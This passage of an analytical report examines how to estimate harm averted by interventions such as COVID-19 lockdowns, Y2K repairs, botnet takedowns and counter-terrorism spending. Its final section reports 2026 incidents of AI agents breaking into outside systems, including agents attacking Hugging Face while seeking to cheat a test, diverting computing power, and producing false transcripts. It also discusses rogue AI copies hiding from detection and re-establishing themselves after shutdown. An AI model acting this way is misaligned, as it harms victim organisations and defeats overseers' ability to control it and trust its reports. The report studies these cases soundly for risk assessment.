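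The result also depended on which countries and dates were included. Adding Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal reduced the original model's estimate of the average effect of lockdown from 80% to 73%, and extending the period to July reduced it to 64%.

The mobility model has weaknesses too. People may have stayed at home because governments had already closed schools and banned events, so an early fall in mobility is not necessarily voluntary. The model also can't show whether people would have gone out again without a lockdown, and it leaves room for a substantial lockdown effect in Belgium. Chin and colleagues' first version called the claimed benefits "grossly exaggerated". The evidence better supports the milder wording of the 2021 journal version, *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, which says only that the effects of lockdown are uncertain and depend on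 the model.

Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, found a different problem by rerunning the original code. The model gave the last measure in each country an extra effect specific to that country. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, the last measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that the ban cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. When Soltesz and colleagues replaced the Swedish dates with ones Flaxman's team had used in earlier versions, a different measure came last, and the model attributed most of the reduction in R to that measure instead.

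In a published reply, Flaxman and several co-authors conceded that they should have been clearer about Sweden, and that data from a single country can't separate the effects of the measures. But they argued that data from 11 countries can. Leaving out any one country barely changed their results. In a simpler model without the extra effect for the last measure, the results depended heavily on whether Sweden was included, but even that model gave a 76% probability that lockdown was the most effective measure.

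They also simulated epidemics in which one measure cut R by 59% and the others by about 5%, along with a change in behaviour that was left out of the model. The model correctly identified the strong measure. This is a useful test, but as the reply acknowledges, it doesn't rule out that the model would also report an effect that isn't there.

Two other studies give reason for caution about the size of the lockdown effect. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to American data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of interventions, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily at the time. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe* linked school closures and bans on mass gatherings to fewer infections, but found no additional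 effect from stay-at-home orders.

Much of this argument is about which measure was responsible, but the total of 3.1 million depends on a different assumption, that R could fall only when a government acted. The model therefore counts voluntary caution as an effect of policy. This makes the 3.1 million closer to the effect of everything that reduced contacts, compared with a world in which nobody reacted to the epidemic.

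### Countries that did little about the Year 2000 bug

Sometimes people who skipped the intervention provide a natural comparison. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been small.

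Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small firms in rich countries were unprepared. None of these countries or firms had serious trouble. Quiggin adds that many organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any reported failure of a critical system. He concludes that most organisations could have waited and fixed systems as they failed.

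There are several reasons why the comparison may be misleading:

- **Spending records were poor.** Critics said that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that this was just the running cost of the coordinating body.
- **Some repairs crossed borders.** American multinationals paid for work in other countries. Motorola's $225 million budget included its overseas factories, according to Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.
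- **Software was shared.** The Conversation points out that suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves.
- **Some places had less at risk.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.
- **Many failures stayed private.** In American surveys before the rollover, more than 70% of companies said they had already had date-related problems, almost none of which the public knew about.

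Quiggin answers some of these points. He argues that Italy used computers widely, so low dependence can't explain why it had so little trouble, and that countries with older systems should have had more. He also asks why Australia couldn't have relied on American fixes if other countries could. The hidden failures also support his case, since companies evidently fixed them quickly.

His question about Australia is a good one, but it concerns the value of extra spending by one country. Suppose each country would have had 1,000 serious failures without any repairs. Repairs to shared software prevent 900 of them in every country, and a country that also checks its own systems prevents another 50. That country then has 50 failures, compared with 100 in a country that relied on the shared repairs alone. Comparing the two suggests that repairs prevented 50 failures, when they prevented 950 in the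 country that did its own checks. If every country had waited for others to repair the shared software, none would have avoided those 900 failures.

The comparison is therefore fairly strong evidence that the most exhaustive checking added little benefit, but only weak evidence that the world could have skipped the repairs. A better test would have compared similar firms that ran the same software and recorded every failure, including those they fixed before anyone noticed.

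### Why one model's interval is too narrow

A 95% interval usually describes only the uncertainty that remains if the model is right. This is how Watson and colleagues could get two non-overlapping intervals for deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines.

If several models are equally plausible, an analyst can combine both kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their estimates

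Suppose three models estimate that a takedown averted 60,000, 100,000 and 200,000 attacks, each with a standard error of 10,000. The average is 120,000, and the combined standard error, which includes the differences between the models' estimates, is about 60,000. Publishing one model's result with only its own standard error makes the estimate look about six times as precise as it is. Even 60,000 may be too small, because all three models could contain the same error.

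An interval can also be too narrow for the model it comes from. Germany's health ministry commissioned the Robert Koch Institute, the national disease-control agency, to estimate the effects of the country's pandemic restrictions. In *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2026) reproduced the results, applied nine other methods to the same data, and judged the original intervals "substantially too narrow".

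The institute had treated each day's error as independent of the last, but if R was above the model's prediction on Monday, it was usually above it on Tuesday too. The Durbin–Watson statistic, the standard test for this, is about 2 when errors are independent. Here it was 0.2 or less, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between one day's error and the next. For a simple average, 19 days of such data contain about as much information as one independent day, so the correct interval is more than four times as wide. Weekly counts of attacks can have the same problem when a campaign lasts for months.

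In the new analysis, the effects of vaccination and the seasons remained fairly clear, but those of most restrictions did not. Restrictions in public spaces reduced R under most of the methods Müller and colleagues relied on, but had almost no effect under one that removed changes common to all the German states. The original model also fitted best when restrictions were assumed to take effect one day before they began. People may have acted early, or the dates may be slightly off, but this timing is still a reason to recheck the result.

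Ioannidis co-authored this study, Chin and colleagues' comparison and the lower estimate for COVID-19 vaccines, so the three sceptical papers do not come from independent groups. The papers' published data and calculations matter more than how many there are.

### Estimates by the organisation that acted

An organisation that ran an intervention has an interest in its success, and success is easy to claim when the intervention is preventive. Quiggin points out that managers who paid for Year 2000 repairs could credit the repairs for the absence of failures, while those who advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem, but its official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

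Such organisations may be right, and they often have the best data, but outsiders need the method to find mistakes. Flaxman and colleagues published their code, and Soltesz and colleagues submitted their criticism a week after the paper appeared. The Robert Koch Institute released its results in mid-2023, but released the data and code only in April 2024, after political pressure. Until then, critics could question the method but could not rerun the analysis. Critics can't even question the method behind CISA's $9 billion estimate for its ransomware warnings, because the agency hasn't published it.

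At a minimum, an organisation should publish what it counted, what it assumed would have happened without the intervention, and how it valued each event. It should also report the models it tried and abandoned. Chin and colleagues accuse the Imperial team of selective reporting because the team had the mobility data and the second model before its paper on Europe appeared. Choosing the model before seeing the results would prevent this suspicion. Police plan takedowns months ahead, so they could give an outside researcher their analysis plan before they act.

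### From activity count to tested counterfactual

The checks suggest a rough scale of credibility. Each step up requires evidence that the one below lacks.

| Level | What supports the number | Main estimates at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Activity count | A record of what the responders did | Servers seized in Operation Endgame; addresses "protected" after Avalanche |
| Past damage | Records or estimates of earlier losses | The totals for Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot |
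| Unexplained estimate | A figure for averted harm without a published method | CISA's $9 billion; the $130 million for Hive |
| Modelled counterfactual | A published method whose result depends on one set of assumptions | Flaxman and colleagues' 3.1 million deaths; the 154 million deaths averted by childhood and other vaccines; the 106,000 booter attacks averted in the Hopscotch data |
| Compared counterfactual | Different methods or datasets that agree on the direction, and perhaps roughly on the size | Several million deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines |
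| Tested counterfactual | A comparison that also passes placebo tests | None fully; the 15% fall in UDP attacks relative to TCP attacks after the December 2022 booter seizures comes closest |

The booter comparison does not reach the top level because it was tested on only one placebo date, Christmas 2021, and because the seizures may have affected TCP attacks too. The Hopscotch estimate comes from the same seizures but ranks lower because it fails the Christmas 2021 placebo test.

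The scale ranks the strength of the evidence, so an intervention can rank low and still have averted a lot of harm. The best-known figures for the Emotet takedown describe only past damage, but the takedown kept a major supplier to ransomware gangs offline for more than nine months and may well have averted far more harm than any booter seizure.

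## Setting averted harm against the costs of acting

Anyone deciding whether to carry out a takedown, or to fund the next one, needs to compare the averted harm with the costs. Some of those costs are almost as hard to estimate as the harm.

### What a takedown costs

Staff time is the easiest cost to count, and most of it comes before the raids. If each of the 200 officers in the NoName057(16) operation worked on it for one day, their time added up to less than one person's working year. Ten people working full time on the four-year Avalanche investigation would have cost $6 million, assuming $150,000 a year each.

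Which costs to count depends on the decision. By the time police are ready to act, they have already paid for the investigation, so they should compare the averted harm only with the remaining costs. A government deciding whether to fund such investigations should count all the costs, including those of investigations that never lead to a takedown.

A takedown can also end a useful source of intelligence. The decryption keys that FBI agents copied from the Hive gang's control panel saved victims roughly $0.9 million a week in ransoms, if each key is valued at the average payment per victim. Closing Hive ended the supply of keys but also the attacks that made them necessary, so the loss is limited to the keys that agents could have given to later victims of the same criminals working under another name.

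Operators who stay free after a takedown may rebuild in a form that is harder to attack, for example by finding better ways to hide, as the Carnegie Endowment suggests. It also describes how the FBI disrupted the BlackCat ransomware gang in late 2023 and gave a decryption tool to more than 500 victims, who faced nearly $70 million in demands. Two months later the gang attacked Change Healthcare, an American payments company, which may have paid $22 million. That payment counts as a cost of the takedown only if the gang would not have attacked the company otherwise.

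Rebuilding after a takedown also costs the criminals money. SC Media's *After takedown, are Avalanche and its malware families buried?* quotes a Symantec analyst who expected Avalanche's remaining operators to face mounting costs for new servers and new ways to infect machines. These costs help victims only if they lead to fewer attacks, and the estimate of averted harm already includes that reduction.

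Landesman (2010), in *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?*, argues that takedowns can also impose costs on companies that serve criminals. One internet provider, Troyak-AS, carried almost half of the Zeus botnet traffic that her company saw. Each time a larger network cut Troyak off, it found another, once in less than 24 hours. She presumes that Troyak lost money and perhaps honest customers with every move, which could eventually make serving criminals unprofitable. This is a reasonable argument for repeated takedowns, but she offers no evidence that any provider changed its policy as a result.

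### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

A takedown can also harm people who have nothing to do with the crime. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft took control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives a permanent name, or hostname, to computers whose internet addresses keep changing. Customers use these names to reach home cameras and small websites, but criminals also used them to communicate with infected machines.

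Microsoft had obtained the court order without No-IP's knowledge. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), Microsoft promised the judge that it would block only malicious hostnames and pass on all other traffic. But it had set up its servers incorrectly, and they could not handle the billions of queries No-IP normally received each day.

Microsoft's and No-IP's figures describe different things. Microsoft said criminals had used No-IP to infect and steal data from more than 7.4 million Windows users (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). It listed more than 18,400 malicious hostnames, according to Krebs on Security (2014), but No-IP found only a little over 2,000 of them still active. No-IP puts Microsoft's list at 22,000 and says the seizure cut off nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million customers. That is about 2,500 hostnames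 cut off for each active malicious one, or more than 200 for each name on a list of 22,000.

Microsoft said it had fixed the problem by the next morning, but No-IP denied this. Microsoft returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last on 3 July. No-IP says service was normal within a day of each return, though Lemos reports that the last users came back after nearly a week.

If 1.8 million customers lost service for three days, and a day of service was worth $1 on average (a guess), the damage was $5.4 million. Many customers may not have noticed, but No-IP (2014) describes a man who could no longer check on his ageing father by camera, and a student whose newly published app stopped working and received bad reviews.

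Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike* reports that the seizure affected about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups that the security company Kaspersky was tracking. Kaspersky's site Securelist (2014) called it a major blow, but predicted that the groups would rely more on hacked websites and direct internet addresses, which would be harder to disrupt by seizing domains.

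Suppose each infection cost its victim $100. Microsoft would then have had to prevent 54,000 infections to offset $5.4 million of damage. That number of infections is less than 1% of the 7.4 million users it said criminals had already harmed. Preventing that many seems achievable, even though Microsoft held the domains for only a few days.

However, No-IP says that an email or phone call to its abuse team would have gotten the malicious hostnames removed. If so, the seizure's benefit is only any harm it averted beyond what contacting No-IP would have averted, and the $5.4 million looks much harder to justify. Secrecy may have had some value, since a warning that reached the criminals would have given them time to move.

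Testing can reduce this kind of damage. In 2021 the FBI removed hidden programs that Chinese hackers had installed on email servers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that an outside expert checked beforehand that the method would not disrupt the servers. Before taking over No-IP's domains, Microsoft could have tested whether its own servers could handle the traffic.

### Working backwards from the cost

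Analysts often know the cost of an intervention much better than its benefit. Break-even analysis starts from the cost and works out how much harm the intervention must avert. For a single possible event, the intervention is worth its cost C if

(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ C

An intervention is worth up to (p₀ − p₁)L, where p₀ is the probability of the event without the intervention, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the loss. For example, an intervention that lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million attack from 10% to 6% is worth up to $800,000 a year.

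Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this method to American counter-terrorism. They estimated that governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more alert public removed 50% of the risk and that the extra spending removed another 45%, which they considered generous. If attacks cost $100 million each, the extra spending breaks even at

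$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

The formula gives the number of attacks that would have to occur if there were no security measures at all, though Mueller and Stewart describe it as the number the spending must stop. The extra spending would stop 45% of those attacks, or 750, and 750 attacks at $100 million each add up to the $75 billion.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed without any security | Attacks the extra spending must avert |
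|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion, a high estimate for the 2005 London bombings | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion, as on 11 September 2001 | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in New York | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

Mueller and Stewart returned to the question in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States after September 2001, with 19 deaths in 12 years. They concluded that the extra $75 billion a year was probably not worth it. The FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget is easier to justify. Assuming it removes 90% of the risk, it breaks even if an attack as costly as those of September 2001 would otherwise happen once in 60 years.

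The same calculation works for a takedown. Suppose an operation against the Gootloader malware costs $2 million. At the average loss of $650,000 per known victim, it must avert about three ransomware attacks to break even. The table shows how long the effect must last.

| Victims counted | If the takedown stops all attacks | If it stops half |
|---|---|---|
| Known American victims only | Nearly 7 months | 13 months |
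| Five times as many, if only a fifth are known | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

Police can compare these durations with their own expectations. Europeans who took part in the Emotet takedown told the Carnegie Endowment that they had expected the botnet to return within months, and regarded almost a year as a success. With a similar expectation for Gootloader, the operation would be a doubtful investment if only known victims were counted, but could easily be justified if unreported ones were included. It would therefore be worth finding out how many victims go unreported before arguing about the exact duration.

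An intervention that breaks even may still be a poor use of money if another would avert more harm at the same cost. Mueller and Stewart note that air marshals and airport body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counter-terrorism work. They judge that the marshals and scanners reduce risk negligibly compared with the alternatives.

### When the assumed loss is enormous

Critics of break-even analysis object that it can justify almost anything if the assumed loss is large enough. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes a simplified case based on real American regulations. An agency wants airport scanners that cost $900 million. It can't estimate how many attacks they would prevent, but it concludes that they are justified because a single attack could cost far more than $900 million.

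| Assumed loss from an attack | Fall in probability needed to justify $900 million |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 90 percentage points |
| $200 billion | 0.45 percentage points |
| $5 trillion | 0.018 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Nobody could tell from attack records whether scanners had lowered the probability by 1 in 5,600. An agency that assumes a larger loss can justify a measure by claiming a smaller effect, which is harder to disprove.

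Sunstein replies that officials should give lower and upper bounds for the benefit, or compare it with something that already has an accepted value. For example, the Justice Department required more accessible toilets for wheelchair users, although the cost exceeded the benefits it could express in money by $32.6 million a year. It expected disabled people to use the toilets 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if these users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents per use. For another type of toilet room, with far fewer users, the figure was about $2.20. Most people can judge whether these amounts are reasonable.

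Estimated probabilities can also be checked against outside figures, such as insurance premiums. Mueller and Stewart found that in 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year. This implies that insurers put the annual chance of losing the property at less than one in 30,000. But the government had agreed to cover part of insurers' terrorism losses, so the premium may understate the risk.

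The assumed loss must also be one that the intervention could prevent. Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone worried about a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. Airport scanners wouldn't stop a nuclear bomb that arrived by ship, so the $5 trillion loss doesn't belong in a break-even calculation for scanners. Likewise, a police force that takes down a booter shouldn't count a national blackout among the losses it might have prevented unless it can explain how a booter could cause one.

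Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that bounds solve the problem. Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to make a best estimate, so they may also know too little to set reliable bounds. They can also set the upper bound too low. For example, American agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might fly planes into buildings or that a deep-water oil rig might suffer a massive blowout.

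Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost. Suppose a $1 million takedown has a 95% chance of averting $500,000 in harm and a 5% chance of averting $50 million. It will probably cost more than it averts, but it averts almost $3 million on average, so it is worth doing. Losses from cyber attacks are uneven enough that such cases are common.

Farber's criticism is a good reason to consider rare disasters, but it doesn't justify the scanners. An agency that defends a measure by pointing to a very large possible loss still needs evidence that the measure would make that loss less likely. Without such evidence, we can conclude only that the scanners are worth buying if they lower the probability of the loss by at least the amount in the table.

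### Whether voters reward prevention

Even a convincing estimate may not win public support for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared what the federal government spent on preparing for disasters, such as flood control, with what it spent on relief afterwards. In simplified form, their model was

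vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁·damage + β₂·relief + β₃·preparedness + β₄·previous vote share + error

The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. With both removed, the president's party did better in a county after the government spent more on relief there, but preparedness spending had, on average, no detectable effect on the vote.

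In Healy and Malhotra's separate model of disaster damage, counties that had received more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the next. They estimated that $1 of preparedness saved more than $7 within one cycle and about $15 in all. The ratio is high partly because the government spent so little on preparedness. It spent an average of $195 million a year, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief, while disasters caused $16.5 billion a year in damage.

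The $15 estimate is uncertain. In the model that also accounts for earlier damage and relief, a 1% increase in preparedness reduced damage by 0.106%, with a standard error of 0.041. If the savings change in proportion to that effect, the 95% interval is about $4 to $26 saved per dollar spent. Even $4 would be a good return, provided that nothing else about the counties that received the money explains their lower damage.

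Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might not reward preparedness. One is that nobody can observe how bad a disaster would have been without it, whereas people who receive a relief payment know what they gained. Another is that the benefit of preparedness may come years later, under a different president. Relief also goes mostly to individuals and gets more news coverage than preparedness does. Election results can't show which of these reasons matters most.

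*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In national surveys in 2021 and 2023, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant less money for relief or other programmes, or higher taxes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. They still supported prevention after reading arguments for putting relief first, and many brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it.

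Survey respondents don't have to pay for the prevention they say they support, so the researchers also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. For one measure with earlier polling, support in the poll closely matched the result. These votes are helpful evidence, though officials may put prevention on the ballot mainly where they expect it to pass.

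The two studies can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the candidates had spent, but voters in real elections may never hear about a flood-control grant. Healy and Malhotra measured how much voters rewarded politicians, which depends on voters knowing about the spending as well as approving of it.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think voters care more about relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the researchers told respondents how much their state had spent on preparedness and relief and how much damage it had suffered. On average, respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both. But they were shown figures for past damage rather than averted harm, and seeing past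 damage seems to have made relief as attractive to them as prevention.

In a 2021 study, Bechtel and Mannino came closer to testing an averted-harm figure by asking people about a dam that would prevent $20 million in damage if a flood occurred. Gilens and colleagues report that more than 60% supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on it. The dam would break even at $2 million if the chance of a flood during its lifetime were 10%, and at $14 million if the chance were 70%, so many respondents were willing to pay for a benefit that might never come. This result doesn't show how many of them the $20 million figure persuaded, because that requires a comparison with people who did not see it.

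*Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (Route Fifty, 2021) reports that the same study found opposition to preparedness comes from a lack of information or misconceptions, not from a lack of experience with disasters. If that is right, publishing good estimates should help reduce the opposition.

Counter-terrorism shows that the public doesn't always undervalue prevention. Politicians who support more security, like the managers who paid for Year 2000 repairs, can take credit if nothing happens. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who points out that even an attack doesn't prove these politicians wrong, because they can then call for more security. Takedowns may benefit in the same way, since police announce them and voters are more likely to hear about them than about a flood-control grant.

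Police could test how much the figures in those announcements affect support for takedowns. A survey about funding takedowns could randomly assign people to see the past damage from a botnet, an estimate of the harm averted with its range, or neither. If the first two groups were equally supportive, police could publish the estimate of harm averted, which is the more honest figure, without losing support.

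## Counting the harm prevented by a response to rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control, and it may also copy itself to machines they do not run. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word makes software sound human, but this definition does not depend on motives. People who stopped such a system would face the same problem in estimating the harm they averted as police do after a botnet takedown.

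By December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into outside computer systems several times, mostly while developers were testing them. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, treats full escape as a separate kind of event that is still hypothetical but perhaps near. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, also writes that an escape could be near. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that self-replicating AI will arrive soon. Analysts can use the break-ins so far to learn how to count break-ins, but not to determine how fast a population of copies would grow or how quickly it would return after a response.

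### The harm recorded in 2026

Most of the entries below come from Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion come from *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the April start date for the Anthropic incidents comes from US Rep. Lieu's office.

| Target and date | Recorded harm | Disclosed | Who reported the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Intrusion into a production database | 16 July | Hugging Face, later OpenAI and METR |
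| Three organisations, from April | Unauthorised access | 30 July | Anthropic |
| One company, date not given | Unauthorised access | 5 August | Meta |
| Three companies, May | Unauthorised access | 18 September | Google |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Intrusion, no personal information accessed | 24 September | Australian government |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Failed attempts, no sign of compromise | 28 September | Transluce and the Canadian government |
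| Philadelphia police website, 18 July | One false tip, marked as spam | 9 October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut out its intruders two days after they got in. It didn't know whose they were until 21 July, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, identified them as its own. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

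Most of the other incidents took months to become public. The false tip took 83 days, the Medicare intrusion 98, and the two Canadian attempts 111 and 123. These figures are upper limits on the time to detection, because a developer may know about an incident long before anyone discloses it. Techdirt says this apparently happened when OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki.

Slow disclosure can make a response look more effective than it was. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate, each comes to light after three months, and developers tighten their security at the start of October. An analyst who counts known incidents in early December will find none since early September and may credit the new security, although the rate never changed. Waiting until spring would be safer, as would comparing only incidents that came to light within the same number of days of happening.

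The timeline doesn't give losses in money. The loss would be easier to estimate for a case from March, in which a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). An analyst could value the diverted computing power at the rental price of the hardware. No law required the developer to disclose the case, so similar cases may be missing from any count.

Outside investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had previously assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators were two employees and a contractor sent by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*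 (2026). Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600.

The same incident can therefore correctly be counted as one break-in, 700 agents or 17,600 actions. The harm to Hugging Face is the same whichever count an analyst uses, so multiplying the average loss from a break-in by 700 would make the estimate 700 times too high.

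Even with these counts, it is unclear how much harm Hugging Face averted by shutting the agents out. METR found that the agents were looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If they had what they needed by 13 July, they might have left anyway, and shutting them out would have averted almost no harm. The averted harm could be much larger if they would have stayed or gone on to other companies. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm that will prevent either.

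### The four factors for a population of copies

If copies of a model established themselves on computers their developer doesn't control, the harm averted by a response would still be the baseline rate multiplied by the share suppressed, the duration and the unit loss. Much of the harm would resemble that from a botnet, so analysts could count it in similar ways.

| Harm | What to count | Value | Main records |
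|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing | Hours of unauthorised use | Rental price of the same hardware | Cloud providers' logs and bills |
| Fraud | Payments by deceived victims | Amount lost | Banks and police |
| Break-ins | Organisations entered | Repairs, downtime and harm from stolen data | Victims and insurers |
| Injury and death | People harmed, for instance when a hospital's systems fail | Reported separately from money | Hospitals and death registers |

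*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical case that would fit this table. An agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. If there were 300 victims and each lost $650,000, the average for known victims of the Gootloader malware, the harm would total $195 million. Making this estimate would not require establishing what the agent was trying to achieve.

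The baseline rate is much harder to estimate. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which gives a rate of about two per 100,000 runs. This figure is more useful than most on the subject because it has a denominator. But even if every run carried the same risk, three events are consistent with a true rate between about 0.4 and 6 per 100,000, a 14-fold range. The rate also comes from tests, and copies at large might cause harm far more often.

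Fortune's commentary on the March cases draws a stronger conclusion from the same number of events: "Three in three weeks is a pattern." A rate estimated from those three events has the same 14-fold range, and the period may be unusual, since a writer is most likely to notice incidents when several happen close together.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* provides a longer public record, but it collects incidents from media reports, so its counts can rise because journalists have become more interested in them. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though this could just mean that there is more AI news.

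Analysts would also have to separate the copies' break-ins from those of criminals who use AI tools. When RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked participants to plan the American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need. Attribution is already a problem with small incidents. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, said the attempts on the Canadian website resembled earlier activity by OpenAI agents, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. If analysts mistakenly include human crime in the baseline, they will overstate the harm the response could have averted.

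To estimate the share of a botnet they have suppressed, police can usually count the infected machines that contact a sinkhole. Copies of a rogue AI might not need a central server, so there might be no equivalent count. Some copies could also reduce their activity once a response began, so a fall in visible activity could mean either that copies had been stopped or that they were hiding. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

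Victims' reports and cloud bills are safer sources than the agents' own logs because the agents don't write them. In the Hugging Face investigation, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were false, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An error of 7% would hardly affect a total if it were random, but it could matter a great deal if the false transcripts concealed the most harmful actions.

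How long the effect of a response lasts could vary even more than it does for botnets. A booter's owner has to register a new domain and tell customers, whereas surviving copies of a rogue AI might restart with no human help. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power probably won't work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

Analysts often assume that without a takedown, a botnet would have kept attacking at about its recent rate, but a population of rogue AIs that copies itself may grow until it runs out of suitable hardware. Perrigo's comparison with an invasive species applies because the harm averted by removing a few early arrivals includes the harm all their descendants would have done. Analysts could simulate that growth, as epidemiologists do for a world without vaccines, but they would have to guess the growth rate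 until somebody had observed at least one such population growing.

### An invented population of 5,000 copies

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5,000 copies of a rogue AI each cause $2,000 of harm a week, about the cost of running a $12-an-hour server continuously, for a total of $10 million a week. A response that stops all of them for 12 weeks averts $120 million of harm. If replacements appear after three weeks and do as much harm as the originals, the response averts only $30 million.

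Now suppose that the population would have grown by 10% a week without the response. If it stays inactive for the full 12 weeks, the averted harm is

$10 million × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹¹) ≈ $214 million

This sum leaves out some of the averted harm if the copies return after 12 weeks. Without the response, there would have been about 15,700 copies by then. If only 5,000 return, the response still averts about $21 million of harm in the following week, and it keeps averting harm until the population catches up with the size it would have reached without the response.

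Even within the 12 weeks, the estimate of averted harm depends heavily on the growth rate. It is $159 million at 5% a week and $396 million at 20%. Officials who had seen only the first few weeks of growth might be unable to tell which rate was closer to the true one.

Suppose the response costs $500 million. The counted harm prevented is less than that in all three main cases, so to break even the response must also lower the chance of something much worse. The last column below shows how much it would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe to make up the difference.

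| Case | Counted harm averted | Shortfall | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for 12 weeks | $120 million | $380 million | 0.038 percentage points |
| Replaced after 3 weeks | $30 million | $470 million | 0.047 percentage points |
| Stopped for 12 weeks, would have grown 10% a week | $214 million | $286 million | 0.029 percentage points |

The counted harm varies sevenfold between the cases, but the reduction needed varies by a factor of only 1.6, so more accurate counting would do little to settle whether to spend the $500 million. It could settle the question for a $100 million response, which would pay for itself if the copies stayed away for 12 weeks but lose $70 million if they returned after three weeks.

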